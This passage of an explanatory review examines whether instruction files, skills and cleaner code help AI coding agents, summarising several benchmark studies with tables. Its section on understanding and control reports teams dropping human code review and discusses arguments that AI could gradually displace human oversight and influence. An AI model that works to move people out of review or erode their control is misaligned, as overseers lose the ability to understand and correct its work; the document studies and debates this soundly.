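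The main reply to this argument is that training cannot supply facts about a particular project. Shihipar tells developers to describe the repository briefly in their instruction files, leave out anything obvious from the repository's own files, and spend most of the space on "gotchas", such as a rule that all type definitions belong in one file. Lopopolo made a related point in a talk, describing the harness mainly as a way to deliver requirements when they become relevant, rather than as an elaborate substitute for the agent's own ability.

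Some facts need to be written down, but better models can work out others. A capable agent might learn which package manager the ferry company uses from the files that the package manager generates, and it might recognise generated code from a notice at the top. But if the harbour authority has approved the child fare only until January and nobody has recorded this, an agent can't learn it from the code. Someone has to record it, though not necessarily in an instruction file. Claude Code now saves some useful facts automatically, so the need to record facts doesn't justify any one format.

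The time a change takes also matters. A line about the child fare takes a minute to write and may prevent an expensive mistake. A reorganisation that takes one engineer three weeks, or 120 hours, and saves the team two hours a week needs 60 weeks to break even. If a new model removes the benefit after six months, the team will have recovered less than half of the time it spent. The prospect of better models is therefore a strong reason to avoid large, model-specific projects but only a weak reason to avoid short notes.

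### Understanding and control may move away from people

Critics can also accept that an adaptation works and still object to its effect on the people around it. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011) uses the term "enveloping" for the general pattern of shaping an environment around what a machine can do. The term comes from robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space it can reach.

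A dishwasher's envelope is a closed box with racks that hold the plates where the water can hit them, so the machine doesn't need to find, pick up and scrub each plate as a person would. The result is indistinguishable from washing by hand, although the process is drastically different, according to an introduction to a symposium at Syndicate. Factories extend the idea to whole buildings. Floridi argued that this practice was now spreading everywhere. Driverless vehicles, for example, were in his view having less trouble because their surroundings suited them better, not because they had become intelligent.

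OpenAI's agent-first repository fits this description. Its fixed layers, linters and repair messages keep Codex in conditions where it works well. Floridi worries that people may then have to adjust to the machine because that is the best, or only, way to get things done. A household with a dishwasher starts buying dishwasher-safe plates, which does little harm. A software team might arrange its code around an agent until nobody can comfortably work on it without one, which would matter much more.

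In *Enveloping the World* (2013), Floridi calls adapting the world to machines a great opportunity and asks how to get its benefits, rather than concluding that people should stop. His earlier essay suggests rejecting the worst distortions and tolerating others, especially when they don't matter or are temporary. He also assumed that machines had very limited abilities. Today's agents can do useful work in repositories that nobody prepared for them, and better models should need even less preparation. If the people who advise waiting are right, some of the pressure Floridi described will ease.

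Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, uses "cognitive debt" to mean the growing gap between what a system has become and what its team understands about it (Storey, 2026). It resembles "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey builds on Peter Naur's idea that a program is not only source code but also a theory, held by its developers, of what the program does, how it carries out their intentions and how they can change it. In her account, developers could lose that theory even if the agents they use are very capable and write perfectly readable code.

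Storey's example is a student team in an entrepreneurship course. By the seventh or eighth week, the team couldn't make simple changes without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but when she talked with them, she found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. This is good evidence that a team can lose its understanding within weeks, but weak evidence about AI, because Storey doesn't say how much of the code an AI wrote or whether the students had adapted anything for one.

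Some readers objected that this is just poor engineering, and that specifications, reviews and tests should prevent it. In a follow-up, Storey agrees in principle but thinks that incentives have changed. When new code takes little effort to produce, a system can change faster than its team can understand it, so even disciplined teams have to slow down deliberately. She suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before release. By contrast, OpenAI's agent-first team makes human review optional.

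Better documentation won't necessarily solve the problem. Storey has since distinguished cognitive debt from "intent debt", which builds up when a team fails to record its goals and reasons. A project can have little intent debt and still have a lot of cognitive debt. OpenAI keeps plans and decisions in the repository, where the next agent can use them, but an engineer learns nothing from them without reading them.

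*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a much broader version of the concern. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, but also by being needed. If AI replaces that work, much of this influence could disappear even if no AI disobeys its instructions or seeks power.

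They expect competition to make this hard to resist. A company that insists on close human oversight may fall behind one that gives its AI systems more freedom. They also suggest that once AI systems create and spread cultural works, those that the systems understand easily may have an advantage. In their more extreme scenarios, AI systems could write laws that favour "machine-compatibility over human understanding", and citizens would need an AI to navigate them.

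The same reasoning applies to software on a smaller scale. At present, a programmer who changes the ferry company's fares has to read the code and may notice that it overcharges disabled passengers. This check is unplanned and happens because the company needs someone to read the file. If an agent makes every fare change and all the tests pass, the company gets its changes sooner but loses this check. A competitor that still has people read the code may look slow. Adapting the code to agents would contribute to the loss by making it easier to leave people out.

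Lopopolo answers that people keep the important decisions, and his article's motto is "Humans steer. Agents execute." Böckeler takes a middle position. She thinks a good harness should direct human effort to where it matters most, without necessarily trying to eliminate it. Written rules and enforced checks are a form of control, and a linter can check every change, which a tired reviewer cannot. But people need some understanding of a system to decide what its rules should be, so steering works only if it leaves them with enough of that understanding.

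Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, describe feedback that makes the danger worse but neglect feedback that would slow it down, such as people noticing changes, organising and resisting. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Several of Storey's readers showed this kind of response on a small scale. They reacted to their own confusion with stricter reviews, tests that record intentions and throwaway prototypes, and some used AI to reduce the effort involved.

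Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that people might fail because companies that gain economically from AI can use their power to influence politics and culture too. That would make resistance harder, but it doesn't show that it would fail. A software team also has a much easier task than a whole society, since it can simply decide to start reviewing its changes again, provided that someone still knows enough to do it.

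### What has already happened

The claim that people could lose understanding and control in this way is well supported. Storey's students lost their shared understanding in half a semester, and the commercial reasons to skip review are easy to see. Kulveit and colleagues argue mostly about what would or could happen, and they do not claim to have measured it in software teams.

There is also direct evidence that some people are withdrawing from review. Wu told Willison that the Claude Code team is trying to reach a point where "humans don't need to be in the loop". The people responsible for the most critical code still review changes to it by hand, but Claude alone now reviews many changes to the outer parts of the product. Wu says this shift took more than six months. The team removed human review for particular files after finding that Claude caught all the issues in them, and it turns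 changes that cause incidents into new tests for the reviewer. This process is careful, but the team could only check Claude's reviews against issues that somebody had found.

Evidence that understanding has declined is thinner. Storey reports that Willison and other programmers describe getting lost in their own projects and finding it harder to add features with confidence. In *Cognitive debt*, a later article for a newsletter on developer productivity, she says practitioners confirmed that the problem was a significant challenge. The accounts are credible, but people who recognised the problem had more reason to reply to her than people who didn't.

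None of this shows that adaptation is to blame. People may read less code because agents produce too much of it, or because the models have become more reliable. An untidy repository with no instruction file could leave its owners just as confused. These accounts also don't show that the loss is permanent.

### Where the two sides differ on the facts

If experienced programmers already find a repository clear, Thomas's conclusion suggests that an instruction file or a new layout would do little to raise the agent's pass rate, the share of tasks in which its change passes tests it hasn't seen. By contrast, sshh would expect a redesign to make a large difference. Changes that help agents may also make the code harder for people to work with. Unless this is rare, a team has to decide whether to put people or agents first.

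People also disagree about how long the benefits last. Lopopolo expects good engineering to remain useful with any model. Rajasekaran's experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 suggests that some helpful structures will last and others won't, and that it is hard to guess which. Researchers could test this by keeping a repository's adaptations the same while changing the model, and recording separately whether the project facts and the workarounds for the model's weaknesses still help.

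A useful test of how adaptation affects control would compare teams that receive the same amount of agent-written code, some with adapted repositories and some without. Comparing an agent-first team with one that writes its code by hand would mix the effect of the adaptations with the effect of no longer writing the code. The first comparison could favour adaptation, since a strict layout and up-to-date documents might help people find their way around code they didn't write.

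The two sides also disagree about how much harm it does when people no longer understand the code. Lopopolo's team accepts more mistakes because agents can correct them with little effort. Storey's students reached a point where even a simple change broke something else. A team would need to record how often its agents fail to repair a fault, and how long a person then takes to find it, to know which outcome is more likely.

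## Do instruction files help coding agents?

The simplest way to test an instruction file is to give an agent the same task with and without it, then run the same hidden tests on both results. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) did this with four agents in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* and found that the pass rate hardly changed, as we would expect from Thomas's view of clear code.

### Four agents, with and without a file

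The researchers used two sets of Python tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from issues (reports of faults or missing features) in 11 popular projects. None of these projects had an instruction file, so each agent generated one with the command its maker recommends. The researchers built the second set, CTXBENCH, to test instruction files that developers had committed. It has 138 tasks from 12 less popular repositories. They had GPT-5.2 select suitable pull requests, write a precise task description for each and generate tests. They then checked the results by hand and edited the tests for 25 tasks, for example so that a correct change would not fail because of the wording of an error message.

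On CTXBENCH, each agent tried every task once without a file, once with a generated file and once with the developers' own file. These were the pass rates:

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
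| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Generated files lowered the average by about 2 percentage points on CTXBENCH (p = 0.37) and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87). The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the files had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and all three values here are well above that.

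The paper also reports that developers' files did 7% better than generated ones. This is a relative difference, unlike the other changes, which are in percentage points. The pass rate was 62.0% with developers' files and 57.8% with generated ones, a gap of 4.2 points. This is the only significant difference in pass rate among the four main comparisons (p = 0.038).

Individual rows of the table are weak evidence because each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. The 8-point gain for Qwen3-30B-Coder and the 3-point loss for Sonnet 4.5 could both be due in large part to chance.

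The effect on cost is much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. With Sonnet 4.5, for example, a CTXBENCH task cost $1.15 without a file, $1.33 with a generated one and $1.30 with the developers' own.

### What the agents did with the files

Instruction files changed how the agents worked. When a file mentioned `uv`, a Python package manager, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They used a project's own tools 2.5 times per task when the file named them and almost never otherwise. With an instruction file, they also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. GPT-5.2 used 22% more reasoning tokens on SWE-bench Lite when it had a generated instruction file.

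Most of the generated files contained an overview of the repository, and so did 8 of the 12 files written by developers. To find out whether these overviews helped, Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the real fix had changed. The instruction files didn't meaningfully reduce that number for any of the agents. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with the files, because it ran several commands to find the instruction file and then read it again, although the harness had already put the text in the model's context window.

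The overviews may have been useless because they repeated information already in the repositories. In a further test, the researchers generated the instruction files and then deleted all the other documentation, including Markdown files, example code and the `docs/` folder. The generated files then raised pass rates by an average of 2.7% across the three models tested (all but Sonnet 4.5), and did better than the developers' files. A generated file might therefore help a project with no README, but in a well-documented project it mostly repeats the existing documentation.

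Part of the extra cost came from testing. When the researchers removed the testing section from the generated files and had GPT-5.2 repeat the tasks, the average cost fell by 21% on CTXBENCH and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in the pass rate. The additional tests may still be useful. CTXBENCH's hidden tests cover 75% of the changed code on average, so an agent that tests more could prevent faults that the benchmark would miss.

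### Missing knowledge or missing skill

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) looked more closely at why agents fail. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, all from three Python repositories. Each agent worked without instructions, with the full AGENTS.md, or with a folder of wiki pages it could open as needed. The agents attempted each task three times in each condition, for a total of 288 runs.

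| Condition | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Khatri also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect larger than a chosen size. The test ruled out differences between conditions of 10 points or more for Claude Code and 15 or more for Codex. These limits offer only limited reassurance, because most tasks passed every time or failed every time, whatever instructions the agent had. Khatri calculated that an experiment with 17 tasks would detect a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

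Khatri read the failures that came closest to passing and concluded that the agents had lacked implementation skill. In one task, the agent needed to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, it built a complete compiler optimisation but introduced a bug. Khatri then reran two of the near-misses, 36 times in all, and AGENTS.md never turned a failing task into a passing one. Claude Code passed the login task in two of three attempts without instructions, one of three with AGENTS.md and none with the wiki.

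Skill and knowledge are harder to separate than this suggests. A developer could add "Renew tokens before they expire" to an instruction file after seeing the mistake once. Khatri tested the files as they were and left open whether instructions written for a specific task would have helped.

One instruction did seem to change how an agent worked. The AGENTS.md of opshin, the compiler project, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without any instructions, Sonnet 4.6 started the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt. With AGENTS.md it did so 2.44 times, and with the wiki 1.67 times. Its average running time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. The result covers only five tasks, Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact, and GPT-5.5 did not get faster. Still, the warning plausibly explains the change, since without it an agent would have to spend time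 finding out that the suite is slow.

### How a file can save time or waste it

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a larger saving. They had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate 124 merged pull requests from ten repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run time fell by 28.6%, from 99 seconds to 70, and the median output fell by 16.6%. But agents read far more text than they write, and median total tokens rose by about 1%. They did not test whether the changes were correct, and inspected 50 results by hand only to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt.

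Lulla and colleagues found that agents finished sooner with an instruction file. This doesn't conflict with the pass rates in the other two experiments, because a file can make an agent faster without making it right more often. It is harder to reconcile with Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that agents took more steps with a file. Khatri suggests that the choice of agents explains some of the disagreement, and describes Gloaguen and colleagues' agents as Claude-based. However, three of the four models in that experiment came from other suppliers, and two of those ran in Codex.

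A better explanation is that the files contained different instructions. An instruction to run every test after each change will slow the agent down, while a warning that the tests are slow may save it time. The size of the tasks probably matters as well, because finding the right command can be a large part of the work on a small change. Lulla and colleagues chose pull requests with at most 100 changed lines, whereas the average CTXBENCH change had 119.

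Lulla and colleagues suspect that their agent finished faster because the files saved it some exploration, but they did not check this in the agent's records. Gloaguen and colleagues did check, and found no such saving in their own repositories. Nobody has yet shown what caused the faster times.

### Length, position and contradictions

Developers are often advised to keep instruction files short, put the important rules first and remove contradictions. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested this advice with a rule that no agent would follow by accident. The rule required every new or changed function to begin with the comment `// @tracked`. McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Sonnet 4.6, and counted how many functions had the comment.

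Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule in 60.0% of functions when the instruction file had 25 lines and in 64.0% when it had 500. Moving the rule from the top of a 250-line file to the bottom lowered the rate from 67.7% to 61.8%, which could be chance. Adding a second file that forbade the comments the rule required made no difference. There is good evidence that length and contradictions have no effect. For the rule's position, and for splitting the instructions across several files, the experiment only rules out effects larger than about 6 percentage points.

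Anthropic warns that Claude follows long files less reliably, but McMillan found no sign of that in files of up to 500 lines. However, the experiment measured compliance with one simple rule surrounded by padding. A file with a hundred rules that all apply to the same change would be a harder test.

The task affected compliance much more than the instruction file did. Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 84.4% of functions when it built a button but to only 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function in a session. McMillan noticed this decline while analysing the data, and it varied a lot between tasks, so it still needs to be confirmed in a separate experiment.

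Across all five tasks, more than a third of the functions lacked a one-line comment that the file required. This is compatible with the high rates of tool use that Gloaguen and colleagues found. An agent may choose the right package manager whenever it installs something and still omit a comment on its twelfth function, whereas a linter would catch every missing comment.

### Expert rules against random ones

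*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared rule files with different contents. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 attempted 58 tasks of medium difficulty from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked collection of real GitHub issues. It solved 50.0% of them without rules, and 63.8% both with rules the researchers had written as best practice and with three randomly chosen public rule files. With rules for the wrong kind of programming, it solved 58.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that having rules makes the agent more careful, and that the content of the rules matters much less.

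The 50.0% baseline weakens this argument because it comes from one attempt at each task. In Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, the same agent without rules solved 60.3% of the same tasks over three attempts. In a later experiment on 35 tasks, it solved 65.7% with a set of 18 hand-written rules and between 68.6% and 74.3% without rules. No single set of rules beat the baseline by a significant margin. Zhang and colleagues point out that all seven sets they tried beat it, which they calculate would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.008). But all seven comparisons use the same baseline, so bad luck in the baseline attempts would make every set of rules look good.

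The experiment therefore gives little reason to think either random or expert rules help. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) also reports no gain from public rule files. The pass rate was 49.8% with them and 50.2% without rules.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend writing "do not" rules instead of "do" rules. They removed each of the 18 rules in turn and measured the change. The three rules that seemed to help were all prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". Four positive instructions, such as "follow code style", seemed to do harm, and the other eleven rules made little difference. Only the refactoring rule had a significant effect individually, and that effect would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. The pattern changed when the researchers tried one rule at a time on tasks the agent could already solve. "Do not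 install dependencies" had seemed helpful as part of the full set, but on its own it was among the worst rules, and the agent failed 4 of 17 tasks.

SWE-bench tasks may favour prohibitions because each one is a small repair. A team that wants an agent to reorganise old code would not want to forbid refactoring. More importantly, the researchers concentrated on general advice and set aside project-specific rules, which a model can't learn from training. Those made up 64.9% of the 25,532 rules they had collected.

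### Skills that help and skills that do nothing

Experiments on skill files have given very different results. *SkillsBench* (2026) has 87 tasks from eight fields, and skills that people prepared for these tasks raised the pass rate by 18 to 25 points. When an agent wrote a skill in one session and a fresh agent used it in the next, the pass rate was 8 to 12 points lower than with no skill.

In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote ten tasks for each of 98 public software engineering skills and tested the skills with GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, the agents passed 76.6% of the checks without the skills and 76.9% with them. Four skills helped significantly, two did harm and 92 had no significant effect.

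With a threshold of p < 0.05, chance alone would flag about five of the 98 skills even if none had any effect, so the total of six is weak evidence of real effects. The evidence for a few of them comes from what the agents did. The best skill, which raised the score by 17.7 points, covers a configuration library that the tasks expected. Without the skill, the agent wrote its own code instead of adding the library in half of the runs. The skill helped with all three models and on nine of its ten tasks. A skill about asynchronous Python lowered the score by 17 points. Its templates led agents to depart from the task's explicit instructions, for example by putting files in the wrong place.

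The two benchmarks' results probably differ because the skills in SkillsBench fit the tasks more closely. Experts supplied those skills along with the tasks, whereas Han and colleagues began with publicly available skills, many of which describe work that current models already do well.

A skill that fits the task can still fail with a particular agent. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the SkillsBench tasks with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B in three harnesses each. On 37% of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. Some agents struggled to carry out the procedure a skill recommended and would have done better with their own. Cheng and colleagues also tried ranking alternative skills by whether they supported the operations a task required, instead of by how relevant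 they looked. This raised the pass rate of the top-ranked skill by 4 to 6 percentage points, but with 23 tasks that is only about one more task solved.

More detailed wording does not reliably help either. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) compared concrete checklists with general principles, using GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both models did better with a skill than without one, but checklists did not reliably beat principles, possibly because detailed steps interfere with a model's own planning.

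*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined how skills help agents when they are effective. In 65.7% of cases, the skill kept the agent to a steady procedure, and in only 4.5% did it supply a missing fact. A steadier procedure doesn't always lead to a better result. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, summarised in *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), skills changed how agents worked on 49 tasks but barely changed the pass rate.

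### When the model lacks a fact

The largest gain from an instruction file comes from a test in which the model lacked information. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, chose tasks that used Next.js 16 features not yet in models' training data. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports a pass rate of 53% without documentation. A skill containing the documentation also gave 53%, because the agent never opened it in 56% of cases. When Vercel instructed the agent in AGENTS.md to use the skill, the pass rate rose to 79%. With a short index of the documentation in AGENTS.md itself, the pass rate reached 100%.

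The wording of that added line affected the results. When Vercel told the agent to open the skill first, the agent copied patterns from the documentation and overlooked the project's own settings. Telling it to explore the project before opening the skill worked better.

Vercel doesn't name the model or give the number of tasks. All of its published pass rates match fractions of 19, so there were probably 19 tasks, and the difference between 79% and 100% would be four tasks. The index also included an instruction to rely on the documentation over what the model learned in training, which may account for some of the gain. Still, a rise from about half of the tasks to all of them is hard to dismiss.

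Next.js now publishes results for many more models. A task counts as solved if any of four attempts passes.

| Model | Without AGENTS.md | With AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 18% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 100% | 100% |

The second column counts tasks that an agent solved either with or without the documentation, so it can't show whether the documentation did any harm. Older models may also score too low, because tasks they have never run count as failures. Even so, the trend supports the argument for waiting. Five of the current models solve everything without help, either because they learned the new features in training or because they find the documentation themselves. Cheaper and weaker models still benefit from being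 given the documentation, and the next major version of Next.js could make it useful to all the models again.

### What to write down

These results favour a short file of facts that an agent would otherwise get wrong or learn slowly. An unusual package manager or a private build tool belongs in the file, because agents use such tools when a file mentions them but rarely do otherwise. A warning about a slow test suite also belongs there, along with a command for running a single test.

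For software newer than the model's training data, an instruction file only needs to point to the documentation. Next.js adds a block to AGENTS.md that directs the agent to guides installed with the framework, which match the version in use. Vercel's experience suggests putting the pointer in the file the agent always reads, since the agent may never open a skill.

An overview of the repository is harder to justify when the README already contains one. In the ferry company's file, the opening line about `src/api/` and `tests/` probably helps very little. There is no good evidence that general advice such as "write clear code" helps. A generated instruction file is a reasonable start for a project without documentation, but if documentation exists, the developers should cut whatever repeats it.

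A team can test its own file, but it is unlikely to learn much from pass rates on a dozen old tasks, given how many tasks Khatri would have needed. The agent's behaviour is easier to measure. A developer can see within a few runs whether the agent used the right tool, how often it started the full test suite and whether it edited a forbidden folder.

### What the experiments leave out

Hidden tests check whether a program behaves correctly, but many instructions serve other purposes. If the ferry company's agent gives a pull request the wrong title or ignores the team's naming style, all the tests can still pass, but a reviewer has to ask for corrections. An instruction file that prevents this saves reviewers' time without changing the pass rate, and none of these experiments measured that time.

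Gloaguen and colleagues also list security and the speed of the finished code among the things they did not test. A rule against writing passwords to a log could be the most valuable line in an instruction file, yet a test suite would rarely detect a violation.

The repositories were also public, and most of the experiments on whole instruction files used Python, a language the models know very well. A company's private deployment tool is not in the models' training data, so instructions for it might help much more. Vercel's test comes closest to this case because its tasks also depended on information the models had not seen, but Next.js has public documentation that an agent could often look up.

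Every experiment gave the agent separate tasks from a clean start. None followed a project for months to see whether agents with an instruction file leave code that is easier to change. Apart from the Next.js results, the newest models tested with instruction files were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models may need fewer facts from the file or follow its rules more consistently, but nobody has repeated the CTXBENCH comparison with them.

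## Do people and agents need different code?

Adding an instruction file doesn't change the code itself. Developers can also change the code's wording (names and comments), its structure (the size of files and functions, the layers between them, the amount of duplication) or its programming language. People and agents may have the same needs in one of these areas and different needs in another. For example, an agent could need the same clear names as a person but work better with larger files.

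### Names

With a good function name, people and agents can tell what the function does without reading its body. A good name also makes the function easier to find with a text search. An agent working on child fares for the ferry company will probably find a function named `applyChildDiscount` with its first search, but if the function is named `_adj2`, the agent has to open files until it finds the right one.

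*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) summarises two experiments on how models respond to changes in code. Le and colleagues replaced the names in short programs with uninformative ones, and GPT-4o's accuracy at summarising one set of classes fell from 87.3% to 58.7%. The loss was smaller when models had to predict the code's output, so names seem to matter most for working out its purpose. Simoes and Venson asked nine models to rate the readability of twelve Java classes. Changing the names affected the ratings most, removing comments affected them less, and fixing problems found by an automatic code checker made hardly any difference. However, the ratings don't show whether the models could change the code correctly.

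Wrong names can do more harm than meaningless ones. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an experiment in which misleading names hurt older code models' performance more than random strings did. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it reconstructed scrambled code. Misleading names can fool people too, at least until they know the code.

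### Why shorter text can cost more

*Beyond Human-Readable* (Ustynov, 2026) argues that developers should aim for "semantic density" in what agents read, rather than abbreviating it to save tokens. Semantic density is the share of tokens that carry meaning relevant to the task. Descriptive names, type annotations and informative error messages raise it, while boilerplate, the standard text that a language or framework requires around the useful code, lowers it. A developer following this principle would cut boilerplate but not shorten names. Ustynov doesn't explain how to decide which tokens carry meaning, so for now density is a matter of judgement.

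He tested the idea on logs, the records a running program keeps of events. He generated 200 events for an imaginary online shop and wrote them in three formats. In the plain format, one event reads "Payment failed for order #4521: insufficient funds". In the compressed format, it becomes `|E|PS|pf|o=4521|rs=insuf_funds`. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same five diagnostic questions about each version in a fresh session. In a fourth session, it had the compressed log and a script for decoding it.

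| Log format | Tokens in the file | Tokens in the session | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentences | 8,072 | 18,900 | 1 min 36 s |
| Structured fields with full names | 7,106 | 24,000 | 5 min 24 s |
| Abbreviated codes | 6,695 | 31,600 | 7 min |
| Abbreviated codes and a decoding script | 6,695 | 28,300 | 4 min 5 s |

The model answered every question correctly in all four sessions. Compression made the file 17% smaller but the session 67% larger. Ustynov attributes the extra tokens to the model working out what the abbreviations meant. The script saved some of that effort, but the model had to call tools five to seven times, and one call failed.

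This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the structured format, which kept the full names and still needed 27% more tokens than plain sentences. Ustynov also ran only one session per format, with one model. When Trivedi and Schmitt had an agent repeat the same coding task ten times, the highest token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. Token use probably varies less for questions about a log, but one session per format is too few to show how large the effect is. The experiment does show that a task can use more tokens when the file is smaller.

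### Clean and messy versions of the same program

Thomas and Seemann expect small functions and separate modules to help models as well as people. An agent can easily read a large file, but it still has to find the relevant code and check what else depends on it, and everything it reads uses tokens.

To measure this, Trivedi and Schmitt built six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair behaved the same but differed in how clean the code was. Three pairs started from clean private code, which agents made worse by duplicating logic, adding dead code and folding small functions into larger ones. The other three started from public projects, where agents fixed problems that the code checker SonarQube had found. The tests had to keep passing. Both researchers work at SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, and they measured cleanliness by the number of problems SonarQube found.

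They then wrote 33 tasks that described what the program should do without naming any files. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted each task ten times on each version, for 660 runs in total. On average, its work passed almost the same share of hidden tests on the cleaner code (91.3%) as on the messier code (92.1%). On the cleaner code, it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

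The savings came from the 14 tasks that involved several modules. On those tasks, the agent read 10.7% fewer input tokens in the cleaner version and returned to edited files about half as often. On the 13 tasks centred on one very complex function or class, it read 1.8% more tokens in the cleaner version and opened 11.2% more files. Cleaning up that kind of code usually means splitting it, which gives the agent more places to look.

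Two of the tasks suggest that splitting code helps when it gives the agent something useful to search for. In the public project commons-bcel, the messier version handled every type of instruction in two functions that were each several hundred lines long. The cleaner version replaced each with about ten named helper functions. The agent could search for the right helper, and it used 35% fewer input tokens, although the files were no smaller. In another project, genie, the cleanup added helpers around the important logic but left the logic unchanged, and the agent used 8% more input tokens on the cleaner version.

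The average saving is uncertain, even with 660 runs. Outside the six control tasks, the agent used fewer input tokens on the cleaner version in 16 tasks and more in 11. If cleanliness had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 44% of the time. In the control tasks, where the code was identical in both versions, input tokens still differed by 3.8%. There is stronger evidence that the agent returned to edited files less often in the cleaner version, because this happened in all six pairs.

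Trivedi and Schmitt also checked whether comments explained the result. In four pairs, they removed redundant comments and matched the rest as closely as they could. The cleaner code kept its advantage where it had one. In one pair where the cleaner version started with over 8,000 extra lines of comments, its input tokens went from 1.2% above the messier version's to 18% below. Some of that change came from shorter files, and the researchers warn that the results vary too much for precise conclusions. Still, it suggests that comments that repeat the code add to the tokens agents use. This is compatible with Thomas's advice, which didn't call for such comments.

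A 7% saving on tokens would pay for very little refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), so it is a poor reason to start, though a team that already wants cleaner code for its programmers gets the saving as well. SonarSource would presumably have preferred to find a higher pass rate on clean code, which makes its finding of no increase easier to trust.

### Weaker models benefit more

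*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect on correctness, mostly in weaker models. The study used CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that estimates how hard a file is for people to understand. Earlier research found that the score agrees well with programmers' judgements. Borg and Tornhill work at CodeScene, which sells the tool that calculates the score, and their co-authors are at Lund University.

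The researchers took 5,000 short Python programs from programming competitions, half with a "healthy" score of 9 or more and half below that. Each model refactored the programs, and a refactoring counted as broken if any of the program's tests then failed. Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code worked on only 1,000 programs because of their cost.

| Model | Broken, healthy code | Broken, unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
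| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% |

The difference is significant for the first five models but not for the two Claude set-ups. The smaller sample may have hidden a real effect in Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code broke fewer programs partly because it attempted less, often changing only names and formatting. Even for the weaker models, the score was a poor predictor of which programs would fail. Decision trees that combined it with program length and a measure of the model's uncertainty did only slightly better than guessing.

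The experiment gives little support to Tornhill's claim that agents need better code than people do. It had no human participants, and the paper suggests that stronger models can work with worse code. For Sonnet 4.5, the safer range may begin at a score of about 8 instead of 9. A team that gives routine work to cheap models therefore has more reason to clean up its code than a team that uses the best model for everything. The experiment used competition programs, though, which are a narrow test because each is a single file that nobody expects to maintain.

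### Fewer, larger files

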